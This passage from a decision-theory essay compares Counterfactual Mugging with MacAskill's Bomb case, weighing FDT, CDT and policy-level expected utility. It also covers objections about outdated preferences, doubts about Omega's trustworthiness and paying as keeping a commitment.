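Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that these theories get the highest expected utility by the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill objected that this would commit you to outdated preferences. If you started out thinking you preferred avocado sandwiches, but after tasting both you know you prefer hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that the best policy by your starting beliefs was to eat whichever you turned out to like. The two methods therefore give the same answer about the sandwiches, for the same reason they do about Hedden's pills.

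Demski also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. In Nesov's story they get there by a fair coin toss, so Demski would assess their policies over both sides of the coin. A refuser can agree that the toss explains how she got there, and say that she took full account of it when she updated on tails. She and Demski disagree about whether her choice should also be good for the person she would have been on heads.

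### When Omega asks for lives

Some readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* tested the argument for paying by raising the stakes. One imagined that Omega would have explained how to build a safe artificial general intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but now asks you to murder 15 people. Another imagined Omega asking you to blow up the observable universe because it would have filled ten regions of that size with a wonderful future if the coin had landed heads. If the argument for paying $100 is sound, it seems to apply to these cases too. One reader said he would "of course" murder the 15 people, provided Omega was trustworthy.

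Another reader objected that anyone who believes Omega has made such a request is more likely to be insane than right. Someone replied that this avoided the question of what a sane person should do. A reader then imagined a world in which everybody knew Omega and had seen it keep such promises. He felt much less uncomfortable about complying there, and suspected that some of his reluctance had been social.

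Doubts about Omega don't depend on the stakes as much as the objection suggests. Suppose a fraction *g* of all apparent requests are genuine, and an agent who complies loses *c* each time. For each genuine request on tails there is, on average, one game on heads in which an agent who complies collects the prize *r*. Complying is then the better policy when *g* × *r* is greater than *c*. With Nesov's sums, more than 1% of the requests would have to be genuine. The threshold would also be 1% if Omega asked for 15 deaths and would have saved 1,500 lives. So someone who would pay the $100 but wouldn't kill needs a reason other than doubt about Omega, unless a request to kill is itself a stronger sign of delusion.

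An agent who refuses may well have a moral reason. Many people think it wrong to kill 15 people to save 1,500, even when no coin toss is involved, so their refusal to kill for Omega is weak evidence about whether one should update on tails.

### Bomb

MacAskill's Bomb case avoids this difficulty because only the person choosing is at risk. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to see which box you would take, and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. CDT and EDT both imply that you should take Right. According to MacAskill, FDT implies that you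 should take Left.

William MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should respect a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, when you are certain what each act will bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most utility. If this principle is correct, the player in Nesov's case should refuse to pay on tails, because she is certain that she will lose $100 if she pays and nothing if she refuses.

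To see why anyone would take Left, let *e* be the predictor's error rate and *D* the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as your life. Assume the prediction is about what you would do on seeing the bomb. Then the two policies are worth roughly:

```
Take Left even if you see the bomb:   -e × D
Take Right if you see the bomb:       -$100
```

With an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, taking Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Someone who drives across town to save $100 on a television accepts a much greater risk of death.

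People who would take Left almost never see the bomb, whereas people who would take Right see it nearly every time. So a defender of Left can say that MacAskill judges the policy by a disaster that happens once in a trillion trillion games, which is like recommending lottery tickets because somebody won. But unlike someone buying a ticket, the person in Bomb can see what will happen to her. When a commenter called such situations logically impossible, Schwarz replied that they can occur because the predictors in his examples can make mistakes.

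Someone who pays Omega can't say that the bad outcome is too rare to worry about, as a defender of taking Left in Bomb can, because she has to hand over $100 half the time. If you would take Right in Bomb because you are certain what would happen if you took Left, you have the same reason to refuse Omega.

You might instead take Right because you don't believe any predictor could be so accurate. If *D* is $10 million, Left is the better policy only if the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 predictions, and a person looking at a live bomb could reasonably doubt that it is that reliable. Paying Omega, by contrast, is the better policy as long as Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time. So someone could consistently take Right and pay Omega while judging both choices ex ante.

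Bomb is also less clearly defined than Omega's game. One commenter under MacAskill's essay asked what the simulated person saw. If she saw no bomb, she would take the free Left box, so a real person who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. Even an updateless agent would then take Right, because the prediction didn't depend on what she would do on seeing a bomb. A contrary reader could also do the opposite of the prediction in the note, so a predictor who always reported its predictions truthfully would be wrong about her every time. Omega's game avoids both problems, because Omega predicts only what you would do if asked on tails, and it doesn't tell you what it predicted.

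*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) denies that an FDT agent would take Left knowing that she will burn. It relies on the simulation argument that she might be the simulated person, for whom taking Left leads to an empty box. The essay treats Omega's request the same way, comparing the player to someone who wakes in one of two identical white rooms, chosen by a coin toss, and can't tell how the coin landed.

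The argument doesn't apply to a predictor who doesn't simulate anyone. A commenter changed Bomb so that the predictor studies your brain instead of simulating you, and he believed that FDT would still recommend taking Left. Someone who defends taking Left in that version has to say that the best policy justifies knowingly choosing to die.

### Paying as keeping a commitment

Someone who finds both sides persuasive could say that refusing is the rational act, but that a good earlier commitment requires paying. MacAskill moves toward this view with *global CDT*, which applies CDT to people and dispositions as well as to acts. Like Chappell, he thinks a rational disposition can lead to an irrational act. He doesn't regard this as "rational irrationality", because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

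The commitment view adds that people should do what they have committed to. The commitment can be a general resolution that covers Omega's request without mentioning Omega. If Omega later asks you for $100, you pay, though you can still admit that the payment does you no good. You act as an FDT agent would, without claiming that paying is the best choice given your present beliefs.

If the player has resolved in advance to pay, part of the dispute may be about words. A refuser can agree that the resolution was worth making and that keeping it costs $100 on tails, and object only to calling the payment rational. But the player still has to decide whether to keep her resolution, unless she is unable to break it. She may value loyalty to her earlier self enough to pay, but a player who cares only about money has no such reason.

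Nesov's player never resolved to pay. Saying that she should act as though she had means that her choice now should depend on beliefs she never held, and the refuser rejects this. In her case, calling the payment a commitment only restates the dispute.
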